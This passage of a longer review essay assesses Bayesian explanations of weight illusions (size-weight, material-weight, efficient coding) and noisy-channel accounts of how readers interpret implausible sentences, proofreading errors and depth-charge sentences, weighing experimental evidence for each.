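The last step works only if "smaller is denser" means that the small cube is dense enough to outweigh the large one. Peters and colleagues have some evidence that people think this way. They told 30 people that the smaller of two cubes was denser, without saying by how much, and asked them to guess the weights by eye. For each of six pairs of sizes, between 20 and 26 people expected the smaller cube to be heavier. But small everyday objects tend to be only somewhat denser than large ones, and are still lighter.

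The same people lifted the cubes a day or two later. Those who had expected a larger difference experienced a stronger illusion, and the correlation was significant for five of the six pairs. The model had predicted this in advance, which counts in its favour. However, people gave both sets of answers as ratios, and someone who likes extreme numbers will use them on both days. (The paper also gives identical test statistics, to three decimal places, for the strength of the illusion in two separate groups of 30. This is presumably a copying error, and it doesn't affect the correlations.)

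The model can also explain why the illusion reverses in people who train long enough with small heavy objects and large light ones. After such training, the "smaller is denser" hypothesis predicts that the small cube will be far heavier than the large one. That prediction no longer fits two equal weights, so the other hypotheses become more probable.

Peters and colleagues (2018), in *The material-weight illusion is a Bayes-optimal percept under competing density priors*, used simulations to apply the model to the material-weight illusion. This time they gave a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the denser-looking object really is denser. If an object that looks like metal weighs no more than one that looks like polystyrene, this hypothesis fits badly. A vaguer hypothesis, which allows that the metal-looking object might be hollow and lighter, fits better. The model produced an illusion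 in the right direction but didn't correctly rank the pairs of materials by the size of the illusion. To turn probabilities into a percept, the 2016 model picked the most probable ratio, while the 2018 model took the average.

### How uneven precision can reverse a bias

The alternative is to change the likelihood. In the Gaussian formula, the noise is the same for every true value. According to efficient coding theory, the nervous system represents common stimuli more precisely than rare ones, so the noise depends on the prior. Wei and Stocker showed in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood* that this can push estimates away from the prior's peak.

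Their example was how people see the tilt of a line. Photographs of natural scenes contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones. A simple Bayesian model therefore predicts that a line tilted slightly from vertical will look closer to vertical than it is, but people see it as more tilted than it is.

This could happen if the visual system measured tilt with a ruler whose marks were closer together near vertical. Suppose the marks are at 0, 8, 18, 30 and 44 degrees, spaced so that each represents an equal share of the edges in the world. Because of noise, the system is equally likely to read the correct mark, the one below it or the one above it. If it reads 18, the true tilt is equally likely to be 8, 18 or 30 degrees, because the spacing of the marks already takes the prior into account. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the three, 18.7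 degrees. But a line at 18 degrees will also sometimes produce readings of 8 or 30. Averaged over all three readings, the estimate is 19.3 degrees, so the line looks more tilted than it is.

The general result, when noise is small, is

bias ≈ C × slope of 1/p(θ)²

where p(θ) is the prior probability of orientation θ and C is a positive constant. As a line tilts away from vertical, p falls and 1/p² rises, so the bias is positive, which means away from vertical. The prior still pulls the estimate towards vertical, but the lopsided likelihood pulls harder in the other direction.

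In the model, the lopsided likelihood comes from noise inside the nervous system. Noise in the picture itself, such as a jumble of differently tilted patches, widens the likelihood evenly on both sides and gives the prior more influence. This fits people's judgements, which are biased away from vertical and horizontal more for clean patterns than for jumbled ones. A jumbled pattern therefore looks closer to vertical than a clean one with the same average tilt.

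This strongly supports the inference view because Wei and Stocker took the prior from photographs, and the prior determined the likelihood. The model also predicts about 1.5 times as many neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal as to diagonals, close to the ratio recorded in monkeys and cats. The biases in perceived tilt were already known, so they weren't predicted in advance, but there was little room to adjust the model to fit them. A later version also matched biases in the perceived fineness of striped patterns, according to Neuroscience News' *New Theory of How the Brain Generates Our Perceptions of the World*.

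### From tilt to weight

Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, applied the same idea to lifting. Size and weight correlate at 0.67 among everyday objects that people can lift, so the nervous system should be most precise about the weights that are usual for an object's size.

People sense an object's weight less precisely the further it falls below what is usual for the object's size. When a large object is unusually light, what the hand feels is therefore compatible with some much lower weights but only slightly higher ones. The average of these possible weights shifts down, so the object feels too light. A small, heavy object feels too heavy for the same reason. The material-weight illusion follows if the expected weight also depends on what the object seems to be made of.

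Bays fitted the model to the judgements of the 30 people in Peters and colleagues' first experiment, with five adjustable numbers per person. In the model, as in the data, the illusion was stronger for heavier cubes and differed between pairs of cubes with the same size ratio. The density hypotheses had missed both patterns. The model also matched much of the variation in how widely people's answers scattered, which the earlier model didn't address. Older work had found that people are best at telling weights apart when seeing the objects doesn't change how heavy they feel, and the model's precision is likewise highest where the bias is zero.

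But the prior that fits people's answers does not match the everyday objects in Bays's sample, which Peters and other colleagues had measured for an earlier study. With a bell-shaped prior, Bays's formula makes the bias proportional to

d × e^(d²/s²)

where d is the difference between the logarithms of the object's weight and of the weight expected for its size, and s is the prior's standard deviation. An object two standard deviations from the expected weight should then produce 40 times as much bias as an object one standard deviation away. A wide prior avoids this explosive growth, and the median fitted value of s was 3.22, about nine times the value of 0.361 for the measured objects. Bays suggests that the sample of objects may be unrepresentative, or that people have only weak expectations about unfamiliar objects.

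The material-weight data make this harder to accept. Knowing what an object is made of should narrow the range of weights people expect, but the fitted value for these data was 10.3, making the prior three times as wide as the one based on size alone. The two fits used different people and response scales, which may explain part of the difference.

Bays also points out that weight should affect apparent size, though probably only slightly because vision measures size so well. If perception moves away from the size that an object's weight suggests, the heavier of two equally large objects should seem smaller. *The integration of size and weight cues for perception and action* instead reports that heavier objects seemed larger to 21 adults, who felt an object's weight with one hand and showed its size with the other. The simple Bayesian model predicts this result.

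There is somewhat better evidence that noise strengthens the illusion. Smeets and Brenner, in *How wearing a glove affects perceived weight*, had 30 students lift blocks with and without a sturdy work glove. The glove didn't make judgements less precise overall, but the illusion grew in people whose judgements became more scattered, with a correlation of 0.48. When 21 other students pushed hanging blocks, the correlation was 0.32 and not significant. In an efficient-coding model, more internal noise should strengthen the illusion, at least up to a point. But the same thing would happen if people relied more on size whenever they had a poor sense of weight.

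### Cubes of many sizes and weights

Researchers had developed these models almost entirely from pairs of equally heavy objects, which people rarely come across. Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025), in *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, tested the models more broadly with 15 black plastic cubes. In one set, all the cubes had the same density, so larger ones were heavier. In another, all weighed 375 g. In the third, density increased with size. Thirty students lifted the cubes in all 105 possible pairs and gave a number for the weight of each cube, relative to a 375 g reference cube with a value of 50.

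Pisu and colleagues tested what happens when expectation and sensation nearly agree. In other tasks, people blend two sources of information when they differ slightly but not when they conflict strongly. If the size-weight illusion is a reaction to a badly violated expectation, it should disappear or reverse for cubes of similar size. Peters and colleagues' model also predicts a reversal for such cubes, because the evidence would fit equal densities well. But the smaller cube felt heavier in every equal-weight pair, even when the larger cube was 89% as dense as the smaller one.

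The density hypotheses fit the full data poorly, accounting for 41% of the variation in people's biases (R² = 0.41). The best fit gave equal density a prior probability of almost zero, compared with 0.8 in the original model. It also worked only if people expected smaller objects to be either much heavier or much lighter than larger ones, which doesn't match everyday objects.

Bays's model captured the average bias for each cube reasonably well, but it treats each object separately, so it can't explain why the same cube felt different depending on what it was paired with. *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion* (Wolf, Bergmann Tiest and Drewing, 2018) had proposed that people average two estimates of heaviness, one based on felt weight and one on density, because dense things tend to be heavy. This model reached an R² of 0.96 but had the same limitation. Its reasoning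 is also doubtful, because someone who knows an object's size and density can work out its weight exactly, so using density alone as a clue wastes information.

Pisu and colleagues then built their own efficient-coding model, in which perception moves away from the expectation that two objects have equal density. It accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the judged ratios of weights, but they rejected it for two reasons. First, it would naturally make one cube feel heavier and the other lighter by similar amounts, which didn't match people's judgements of the individual cubes. Second, people were most consistent when two cubes had similar weights, whereas in the model consistency depended mainly on how similar their sizes were.

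Their preferred model simply describes the data:

judged weight = C + a·w₁ + b·d₁ + c·w₂ + (e·d₁ − f·d₂) × G

Here w₁ and d₁ are the weight and density of the cube being judged, and w₂ and d₂ are those of the other cube. G is a bell curve that peaks when the weights are equal, and a to f are positive constants. The formula fit the judged weights of individual cubes with an R² of 0.98. For two 375 g cubes with volumes of 650 and 850 cubic centimetres, it predicts that the smaller one will feel about 50 g heavier. If the cubes had very different weights, the same difference in density would add only about 17 g to the difference in felt weight. Experiments with equally heavy objects have therefore made density seem about three times as important as it usually is.

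The figure of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the heaviest cube weighed 3.3 times as much as the lightest, and any model in which heavier cubes feel heavier will account for much of the variation. The formula also has seven adjustable numbers. Pisu and colleagues checked that it could predict the answers of people left out of the fit, but those people had lifted the same cubes. More importantly, the formula doesn't explain why density affects felt weight at all, or why it matters most when the weights are nearly equal. The formula only describes the pattern, so it can't show whether the illusion is a good inference or a failure, though any explanation has to reproduce that pattern.

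### One box that feels heavier than three

A different objection comes from a bar trick. In *"Impossible" Somatosensation and the (Ir)rationality of Perception*, Won, Gross and Firestone (2021) stacked three identical-looking boxes. The top one weighed 250 g and the other two 30 g each. Thirty people lifted the top box alone and the whole stack, in either order, and 90% said that the single box felt heavier than the whole stack. Another 30 people lifted the boxes by small tabs to keep their grip the same, and 80% said the single box felt heavier. When an experimenter placed the boxes on people's open palms, which rested on a table, 90% said so.

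In the ordinary illusion, the small object could have been heavier, but here the single box can't outweigh a stack that contains it. Its probability of being heavier is therefore zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Won and colleagues argue that no series of rational updates could produce this percept. In 2020, they and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum had already argued that limits on memory and computation might excuse estimates that fall short of the Bayesian answer, but not estimates that move in the wrong direction.

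One reply is that people are reporting density rather than weight, since the top box is denser than the stack. Won and colleagues answer that people were astonished by what they felt, and that one box being denser than three is not astonishing. They also doubt that Peters and colleagues' model applies when people lift objects one after another, but this doubt seems misplaced because people in Peters and colleagues' experiments also lifted their cubes one at a time.

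A better reply is that each lift produces its own estimate, and each estimate is possible on its own. A compact 250 g box may feel heavier than it is, and a bulky 310 g stack may feel lighter than it is, for the reason Bays gives. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two estimates. But an ideal observer would compare them, because the box is visibly part of the stack. Accepting this reply therefore means giving up the claim that perception makes the best use of the evidence, unless keeping track of such relations takes more effort than it is worth.

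The existing models also may not predict the effect. With the median values that Bays fitted to Peters and colleagues' cubes, the formula predicts that the stack will feel about 1.2 times as heavy as the single box, close to the true ratio of 1.24. Those cubes had handles, and the illusion is stronger when people can also feel an object's size, so a new fit might do better. But most people had the illusion even when they lifted the boxes by tabs.

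### Progress or accommodation

Peters and colleagues' model seems mostly to accommodate known results rather than predict new ones. Bays objects that no independent evidence shows that people sort densities into three categories. The material-weight version needed new prior probabilities and a new rule for choosing the percept, and it still got the order wrong. The prediction about individual expectations succeeded, but the model failed when Pisu and colleagues tested it on cubes with similar densities.

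Efficient coding is more plausibly progress. Researchers proposed it for independent reasons long before anyone applied it to weight, and it worked for tilt perception with a prior measured from photographs. It also made the Bayesian account easier to test, because the same prior has to explain both the bias and the scatter in people's answers. As Pisu and colleagues point out, a complex enough prior can fit any pattern of bias, so the scatter is the more informative test.

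The models have so far failed that test for weight on the broader set of cubes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each person judged most pairs only twice, and Pisu and colleagues could measure the scatter reliably only across the whole group. But they tried several Bayesian models, including one of their own, and when they ask whether the illusion is Bayesian after all, they answer, "We don't think so". At present, efficient coding convincingly explains the bias in perceived tilt but not the size-weight illusion.

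## Implausible sentences read as sensible ones

"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter, but many readers take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. Unlike the size-weight illusion, this one shifts readers' interpretations towards what they expect, so even a simple Bayesian model predicts its direction correctly. The usual model is the noisy-channel account, which builds on Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. In this account, an error may change the writer's intended sentence before it reaches the reader, who tries to work out what the writer meant.

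Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, asked whether readers do this as an ideal observer would. In their version of Bayes' rule,

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → perceived)

The prior, P(intended), is higher for sensible meanings and common grammatical structures. The last term is the likelihood. Psycholinguists use the term "noise model" for the reader's estimates of how probable each error is.

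Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that there are only two candidates, the literal meaning with a prior of 0.001 and the sensible one with a prior of 0.999. A sentence arrives intact with probability 0.99. "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" turns into the sentence on the page if the writer drops "to", which has a probability of 0.01. Then

literal: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

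non-literal: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999

and the literal reading gets 0.00099 / 0.01098, or about 9%.

"The mother gave the daughter to the candle" describes the same absurd event. But a writer who meant the sensible event must have mistakenly inserted "to" into "The mother gave the daughter the candle". If that mistake has a probability of 0.0005, the literal reading has a probability of about 66%. A particular addition should be less probable than a particular omission, because a writer can omit only one of the few words in the sentence but could add almost any word in the language.

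### Testing the account with absurd sentences

The account predicts that readers will abandon the literal meaning more often when fewer errors would explain the sentence, when the error would be a missing word rather than an extra one, and when the surrounding sentences contain more errors. They should do so less often when more of the surrounding sentences are absurd.

Gibson and colleagues used five pairs of constructions. The table gives one implausible sentence from each pair.

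| Implausible sentence | What the writer might have meant | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| The ball kicked the girl. | The ball was kicked by the girl. | Two omissions |
| Onto the cat jumped a table. | The cat jumped onto a table. | One addition, one omission |
| The businessman benefited the tax law. | The businessman benefited from the tax law. | One omission |
| The mother gave the candle the daughter. | The mother gave the candle to the daughter. | One omission |
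| The cook baked Lucy for a cake. | The cook baked Lucy a cake. | One addition |

Each experiment mixed 10 implausible sentences with 70 plausible ones. A question followed each sentence, such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" Someone who read the candle sentence literally would answer no.

All four predictions held, according to the figures in Gibson's lecture *Language processing over a noisy channel*. People answered literally 93.4% of the time if the sensible alternative required two errors, but only 56.1% of the time if it required one. Within the one-error sentences, the figure was 66.1% for an extra word and 46.0% for a missing one. (In the numerical example, two dropped words would have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, which would put the literal reading at 91%.)

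To test the third prediction, the researchers added, dropped or swapped words in 30 of the 60 filler sentences shown alongside the test sentences. Literal answers to the one-error test sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%, although the test sentences had not changed. To test the fourth, they raised the share of implausible sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen, and literal answers rose from 56.1% to 72.6%. In the example, raising the literal meaning's prior from 0.001 to 0.01 would increase its posterior probability from 9% to 50%.

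The fourth test was flawed because the experiment with more implausible sentences was also longer and had different participants. *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation* (Chen, Washington and Gibson, 2025) controlled for both differences and again found that people who saw more implausible sentences read them more literally.

The evidence doesn't establish that this mental proofreading is "a well-calibrated process", as Bergen described it in MIT News' *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life*. The predictions concern only the direction of each effect, and showing that readers are well calibrated would require comparing their answers with how often writers really drop "to". The fourth effect also looks a little small. The odds of meeting an implausible sentence roughly tripled, from 10:70 to 50:110, but the odds of a literal answer only doubled. That may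 still be reasonable, since participants have encountered mostly sensible sentences throughout their lives.

It is also unclear why answers to the one-error sentences are so evenly split, since a reader who always picked the more probable meaning would read a given sentence the same way every time. The split is partly due to differences between people. Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, note that some participants in these experiments give mostly literal answers and others mostly non-literal ones, so an average near 50% may describe few individual readers.

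### Doubting the writer or one's own eyes

Five years earlier, Levy (2008), in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*, had proposed a similar model with the noise in a different place. Gibson and colleagues' reader sees the words correctly but suspects that the writer made a mistake. Levy's reader isn't sure what the words were. In Levy's model,

P(w | w*) ∝ P(w) × Q(w, w*)

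where w* is the string of words on the page, w is a string the reader might infer, and Q shrinks as the two become less alike. Each letter that has to change multiplies the weight by 2^(−λ), where a lower λ means noisier reading. If λ is 5, inserting the two letters of "it" multiplies the weight by 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

The two models overlap somewhat. Gibson and colleagues list readers' errors among the sources of noise, and Levy suggests that Q could also cover sentences that a speaker didn't intend. But Fang (2023) points out in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)'s Noisy-Channel Inference* that when Gibson and colleagues interpreted their results, they assumed people always perceived the words on the page.

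Eye movements provide some evidence that readers doubt their own perception. "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee" is grammatical and means that the coach smiled at a player to whom someone had tossed a frisbee. But "tossed" looks like a main verb, which would make sense if "at" had really been "as" or "and". In a 2009 experiment that Fang describes, Levy and colleagues found that readers who reached "tossed" often looked back, particularly at the word "at". They did so less often when "at" was replaced by "toward", which doesn't look like "as" or "and", or when "tossed" was replaced by "thrown", which can't be the main verb. This is sensible behaviour for someone unsure of a word they have already read. However, Fang notes that people also answered questions about these sentences less accurately, which is odd if they had gone back to check.

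### Which errors readers expect

A writer could also produce "The ball kicked the girl" through a single slip, by swapping the two nouns. Gibson and colleagues' participants almost always took such sentences literally, so they apparently didn't expect swaps. Poppels and Levy (2016), in *Structure-sensitive Noise Inference*, suspected that readers might still expect swaps between small grammatical words. They showed 60 people sentences such as "The package fell from the floor to the table", which becomes sensible if "from" and "to" are swapped, and asked questions such as "Did something fall to the floor?"

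People gave many more non-literal answers to these sentences than to the ones about kicking, but fewer than to sentences like the one about the candle. A noise model that only counts changed words can't explain why swapping two prepositions should be more believable than swapping two nouns. Readers may have learned this difference from real slips, which depend on the words' grammatical roles.

Readers also adjust to the kinds of errors they encounter. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues (2018) told people they were reading transcripts of someone's speech and asked them to retype each sentence, correcting it if they thought the speaker had meant something else. The 95 sentences included 15 implausible test sentences and 20 in which the errors varied by group. One group saw missing words ("in the nick time"), one saw extra words, one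 saw swapped words ("in the time of nick"), one saw a mixture, and one saw no errors.

"The bat swung the player" is a useful test sentence because readers can repair it in two ways, by swapping the nouns or by adding words to get "The bat was swung by the player". In the larger of two experiments, with 880 people, some had seen sentences with missing words, and their odds of repairing test sentences by adding words were nearly four times those of people who had seen a mixture of errors. Seeing swaps more than doubled the odds of repairing by swapping. People removed words too rarely for the experiment to show a clear change in that repair.

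This supports the account much as training with a new light direction supported the light-from-above prior. But the participants knew they were looking for errors, so the experiment shows how people edit a sentence they find suspicious. They might not do the same with one they think they have understood.

Participants in the retyping experiments inferred swaps more often than any other error, in over half of their responses, but hardly anyone in the question-answering experiments seemed to swap nouns. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference*, investigated this difference in German, where the word for "the" shows who is doing what. "Der" marks a masculine subject and "den" a masculine object, and either noun can come first.

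"Den Gärtner hat der Salat gegossen" means that the lettuce has watered the gardener. Swapping "den" and "der" makes the gardener water the lettuce and turns a rare word order into the usual one. In a large collection of German text, the subject came first in 83% of the relevant sentences and the object in 12%. In Bader and Meng's first experiment, 48 people answered correctly about 99% of the time for plausible sentences with the usual order, but only about 73% for absurd sentences with the object first. Absurd sentences with the subject first caused far fewer errors. Swapping the nouns would make both kinds of absurd sentence equally sensible, so the difference in errors suggests that readers were considering swaps of "der" and "den".

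In the last of the five experiments, the same people both answered questions and made corrections. They swapped the nouns in 78% of their corrections to absurd subject-first sentences, yet answered most questions about these sentences literally. Bader and Meng explain this by keeping the noise model the same and changing the prior. Someone answering a question may suppose that the experimenter wrote the absurd sentence on purpose, whereas someone correcting it knows it is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but Bader and Meng inferred the change in the prior from the same answers it is supposed to explain. The explanation would be more convincing if they had measured people's expectations separately in each task.

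Expectations can also depend on who is speaking. Gibson and others earlier found that listeners rely more on plausibility when a speaker has a foreign accent. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) builds this into the formula by making the prior depend on the speaker's identity, and the likelihood depend on both identity and reliability. The formula also applies to messages instead of whole sentences, so it can cover a single misheard word.

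People with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, are a harder case. Many rely heavily on plausibility and may take "The bunny chased the fox" to mean that the fox did the chasing. The traditional explanation is that they have lost some knowledge of grammar. The noisy-channel explanation is that they expect more errors, perhaps because they often mishear others or make mistakes themselves.

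In the aphasia study, Ryskin and colleagues compared 28 people with aphasia and 19 healthy people of similar age. Someone who guessed on 40% of the sentences and read the rest literally would give non-literal answers 20% of the time, so the researchers corrected for guessing. After this correction, people with aphasia still chose a non-literal meaning more often than the healthy group. But it remained unclear whether they adjusted their interpretations when other sentences contained errors, as healthy adults did. That adjustment would have been the best evidence that they were estimating noise. Without it, they might instead have often lost track of the grammar and fallen back on what usually happens, which would produce much the same answers.

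### Good-enough reading

Good-enough processing explains the candle sentence more simply. The words "mother", "gave", "candle" and "daughter" suggest a familiar event, so a reader may assume that event happened without working out what the word order implies. The best-known evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which readers first interpret in a way that a later word rules out.

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers at first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted", until they reach "ran" and have to treat it as the subject of a new clause. When asked "Did the man hunt the deer?", people said yes more often than they did for a version with a comma after "hunted", or one in which the man hunted a pheasant. Yet they also usually said yes to "Did the deer run into the woods?" They had reached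 the new analysis without fully giving up the old one, although no grammatical analysis makes "the deer" both the object of "hunted" and the subject of "ran".

A man hunting near a deer may well be hunting the deer, so people could have been making a reasonable guess about the scene. To check this, Christianson and colleagues also used verbs such as "dress", which mean doing something to oneself if no object follows. If a sentence begins "While Anna dressed the baby" and "the baby" turns out to belong to the next clause, Anna dressed herself, and there is no particular reason to think anyone dressed the baby. People still often said that Anna dressed the baby, which counts against the guessing explanation.

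Levy replies that readers may infer a missing "it". Both "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods" and "While the man hunted it the deer ran into the woods" are close to the original, and in both the man hunts the deer. Levy gave the model a small grammar based on a collection of American English and ran it on 22 sets of Christianson and colleagues' sentences. For each sentence, Levy counted how many of the 100 most probable analyses had the man hunting the deer. Across nine noise levels, the comma version never had more of these analyses than the garden-path version, and the pheasant version had more in only one case.

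A lingering misreading is therefore not in itself evidence against rational inference. But Levy's count doesn't predict how many people will answer yes. The model also doesn't explain why Christianson and colleagues found that the length of the ambiguous phrase affected how often readers fully revised their first analysis, since inserting "it" should be equally probable however long the phrase is. The effect of length is easier to explain if readers become more attached to an analysis the longer they hold it, as one would expect if the misreading is left over from their first attempt.

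Good-enough processing does not easily explain some other results. Researchers have proposed that readers use a shortcut, assuming that the first noun is the one doing the action. Fernanda Ferreira, one of Christianson's co-authors, found that people often make mistakes when naming who did what in passives such as "The dog was bitten by the man", as the shortcut predicts. But in Bader and Meng's experiments, people read most absurd passives correctly while misreading many absurd object-first sentences. Both kinds of sentence put the doer second, so the shortcut should have caused errors in both. The noisy-channel account predicts the difference, because swapping "der" and "den" is a more likely slip than the changes needed to repair a passive. Bader and Meng suspect that the errors in Ferreira's task arose because people had to recall a name after reading the sentence.

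This refutes the claim that readers use one particular shortcut, but people may still often read superficially. Bader and Meng think readers may use both processes, as Paape has proposed.

Another question is whether people who misread the candle sentence mentally restore the "to". In *How do people interpret implausible sentences?*, Cai, Zhao and Pickering (2021) distinguish revising the grammar from revising only the meaning. Under the good-enough account, readers need only revise the meaning, whereas under Gibson and colleagues' noisy-channel account, they infer a different sentence with its own grammar. A 2023 study by Buxó-Lugo and Slevc, which Bader and Meng cite, concluded that expectations influence the grammatical analysis as well as the interpretation. This favours the noisy-channel account, though it doesn't show whether readers restored a word they knew was missing or thought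 they had seen it.

### Errors that readers never notice

Readers may simply misread the sentence, as they easily do when proofreading. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet", then asked whether anything was wrong. People noticed the repeated "the" only 46% of the time. Skipping one of the two words can't be the whole explanation, because people who looked directly at both still noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. People notice repeated content words, such as nouns, much more often, about 90% of the time according to Bentley's *The Role of Lexical Properties in Detecting Repetition Errors*.

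Readers also overlook swapped words. In a French experiment from 2018 that Fang describes, people had to decide quickly whether sentences were grammatical. They accepted strings like "The white was cat big" more often than strings like "The white was cat slowly". Swapping "was" and "cat" makes the first string grammatical, but not the second. Later experiments found a smaller effect when the words appeared one at a time, and another found the effect in speech, so it doesn't depend entirely on seeing several words at once.

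In that comparison, people miss the error more often when a sensible alternative is available, as Bayes' rule predicts. This shows that they aren't just failing to check word order.

Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, examined readers' eye movements when this happens. Readers who notice a problem and then repair it should pause or look back. In sentences such as "I walk fat my dog every morning", readers spent longer on the swapped words when they later reported an error. When they reported none, their eye movements generally showed no sign of a problem. The same was true of the repeated "the", which they read as if it had appeared only once.

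Staub, McMurray and Wickett (2024) confirmed in *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading* that errors in small grammatical words disrupt eye movements only when readers notice them. Staub, Wolf and Dillon extended this finding in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* to verbs that don't agree with their subjects.

These results fit poorly with the idea that readers first perceive the sentence accurately and then decide that the writer made a mistake. They are compatible with readers correcting the sentence as they perceive it, which is closer to Levy's model and would be an unconscious inference in Helmholtz's sense. Huang and Staub call their findings broadly consistent with rational inference, and suggest how, in a model of eye movements, such a correction could leave no trace.

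Fang argues that misreading may explain Gibson and colleagues' results too. People in those experiments read isolated sentences, so they had little reason to wonder what a writer had intended. A reader who expects "to" before "the daughter" may see it there even when it is missing.

There are two problems with explaining these errors by misreading alone. First, Staub and colleagues' readers overlooked an extra "the" more often than an omitted one, but Gibson and colleagues' readers more often repaired a missing word than an extra one. If the same kind of misreading caused both results, one would expect the same pattern. (The comparison isn't exact, because a word may be unusually easy to overlook when it follows an identical one.) Second, people could reread the sentences. Bader and Meng kept each sentence on the screen beside its question for as long as people wanted. In their last experiment,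 people still gave the wrong answer for 46% of the absurd object-first sentences, even though they knew in advance that some sentences would be implausible. Misreading could explain these errors only if people were confident enough not to look again, or made the same mistake when they did.

Neither eye movements nor error reports are enough alone. Readers who report no error may have repaired the sentence and forgotten doing so, and a pause may reflect puzzlement at the odd event rather than at the wording. An experiment could combine the two measures by asking readers of the candle sentence the usual question and then whether a word was missing, while a camera tracked their eyes. If those who give the non-literal answer pause where "to" should be and later report that it was missing, they have corrected the writer. If they read on smoothly and insist that "to" was there, they probably misread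 the sentence. Smooth reading would also fit superficial processing, so the experiment would need filler sentences with and without errors. Superficial readers may pay less attention to grammar in general when the text contains many mistakes. Readers who are making an inference should respond to the kind of mistake, and restore a missing "to" more often after sentences with missing words than after sentences with swapped ones.

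## The head-injury sentence and the Moses question

A reader can make sense of the candle sentence by just restoring a missing "to". The wrong word is harder to identify in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", and people often need time to see the problem even after someone points it out. Paape, Vasishth and von der Malsburg (2020), in *Quadruplex Negatio Invertit?*, call the effect the strongest and most persistent linguistic illusion known. Psycholinguists call such sentences depth charges, possibly because their effect is delayed, like that of bombs that explode only after sinking.

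Most people also miss the error in "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" They answer "two", although it was Noah who took the animals. Both the sentence and the question are grammatical, so people can't detect the problem by checking the grammar.

### What the sentence literally says

In 1979 the psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich compared the head-injury sentence with one that has the same structure, "No missile is too small to be banned". People correctly take the missile sentence to mean that we should ban all missiles. Read the same way, the head-injury sentence literally means that we should ignore all head injuries.

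| | Missiles | Head injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Start with one case | This missile is too small to be banned. | This head injury is too trivial to be ignored. |
| What that means | Its small size rules out banning it. | Its triviality rules out ignoring it. |
| Add "no" | No missile's small size rules out banning it. | No head injury's triviality rules out ignoring it. |
| Result | We can ban any missile, however small. | We can ignore any head injury, however trivial. |

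If "No missile is too small to be banned" means that all missiles should be banned, then "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that all head injuries should be ignored. The sensible advice would be "No head injury is too trivial to be treated".

The second row shows that the head-injury sentence is odd even without "no", because it treats triviality as a reason against ignoring an injury, when it is normally a reason to ignore one. People do notice this when the sentence begins differently. In *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023) made four versions of each of 32 sentences and asked 58 people to rate how much sense the versions made, from 1 to 7.

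| Sentence | Literal meaning | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored. | Sensible | 5.70 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Absurd | 4.54 |
| No head injury is too severe to be ignored. | Absurd | 4.09 |
| Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored. | Absurd | 3.17 |

Replacing "some" with "no" makes "too trivial to be ignored" much more acceptable, though it doesn't repair the phrase.

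### Too many negations

One explanation is that readers lose count of the negatives. The sentence has four: "no", "trivial" (not serious), "ignored" (not treated) and "too", which implies that something can't or shouldn't happen. If the negatives overload memory, people with better working memory should make fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe a German experiment in which Paape and colleagues tested this. People with better working memory slowed down at the words for "trivial" and "ignored", but they misread the sentences as often as other participants.

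The last word doesn't seem to be the main cause of the illusion either. When Paape and colleagues asked people to finish "No head injury is too trivial to", they typically chose a negative verb such as "ignore", so they had apparently gone wrong before they reached the verb. In experiments by the linguist Ellen O'Connor, changing the verb to a positive one affected the illusion less than changing "no" or "too" did. Sentences with "too" produced the illusion twice as often as sentences with "enough". "Enough" may be simpler because the relation is direct. For example, the older someone is, the more likely they are to be old enough to drive. "Too" reverses the relation, so the more trivial an injury is, the less we should be able to do whatever the verb describes.

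Paape and colleagues also suggested that readers let "no" and "trivial" cancel out, which leaves something like "At least one head injury is too dangerous to be ignored". That would explain why the sentence sounds fine, but not why those two negatives cancel while "too" and "ignored" do not. The illusion also occurs without a negative adjective, as in the real example "No challenge is too big to stop us from saving our children from polio", which literally allows any challenge to stop us.

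### Plausible meanings and irregular grammar

Wason and Reich thought that readers reject the literal meaning of the head-injury sentence because they rely on what they know: people often want to ban missiles but hardly ever want to ignore head injuries. Wason and Reich's experiment supported this, but its sentences were always sensible as a whole when the verb and noun were a plausible combination, and always absurd when they were not. It was therefore unclear whether the combination or the meaning of the whole sentence mattered. A 1985 study found no relation between people's beliefs and their mistakes, but it used only eight sentences.

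Later evidence is better. Zhang and colleagues asked 31 people how far they agreed with the sensible version of each sentence. Agreement ranged from 6.61 out of 7 for treating head injuries, however trivial, to 3.09 for abandoning artificial ingredients, however harmless. The more people agreed with the sensible version, the higher the other group had rated the depth-charge sentence. Paape and colleagues had found the same pattern with 32 German sentences. Paape (2023), in *The Role of Incremental and Superficial Processing in the Depth Charge Illusion*, combined data from six experiments and also concluded that world knowledge drives the illusion.

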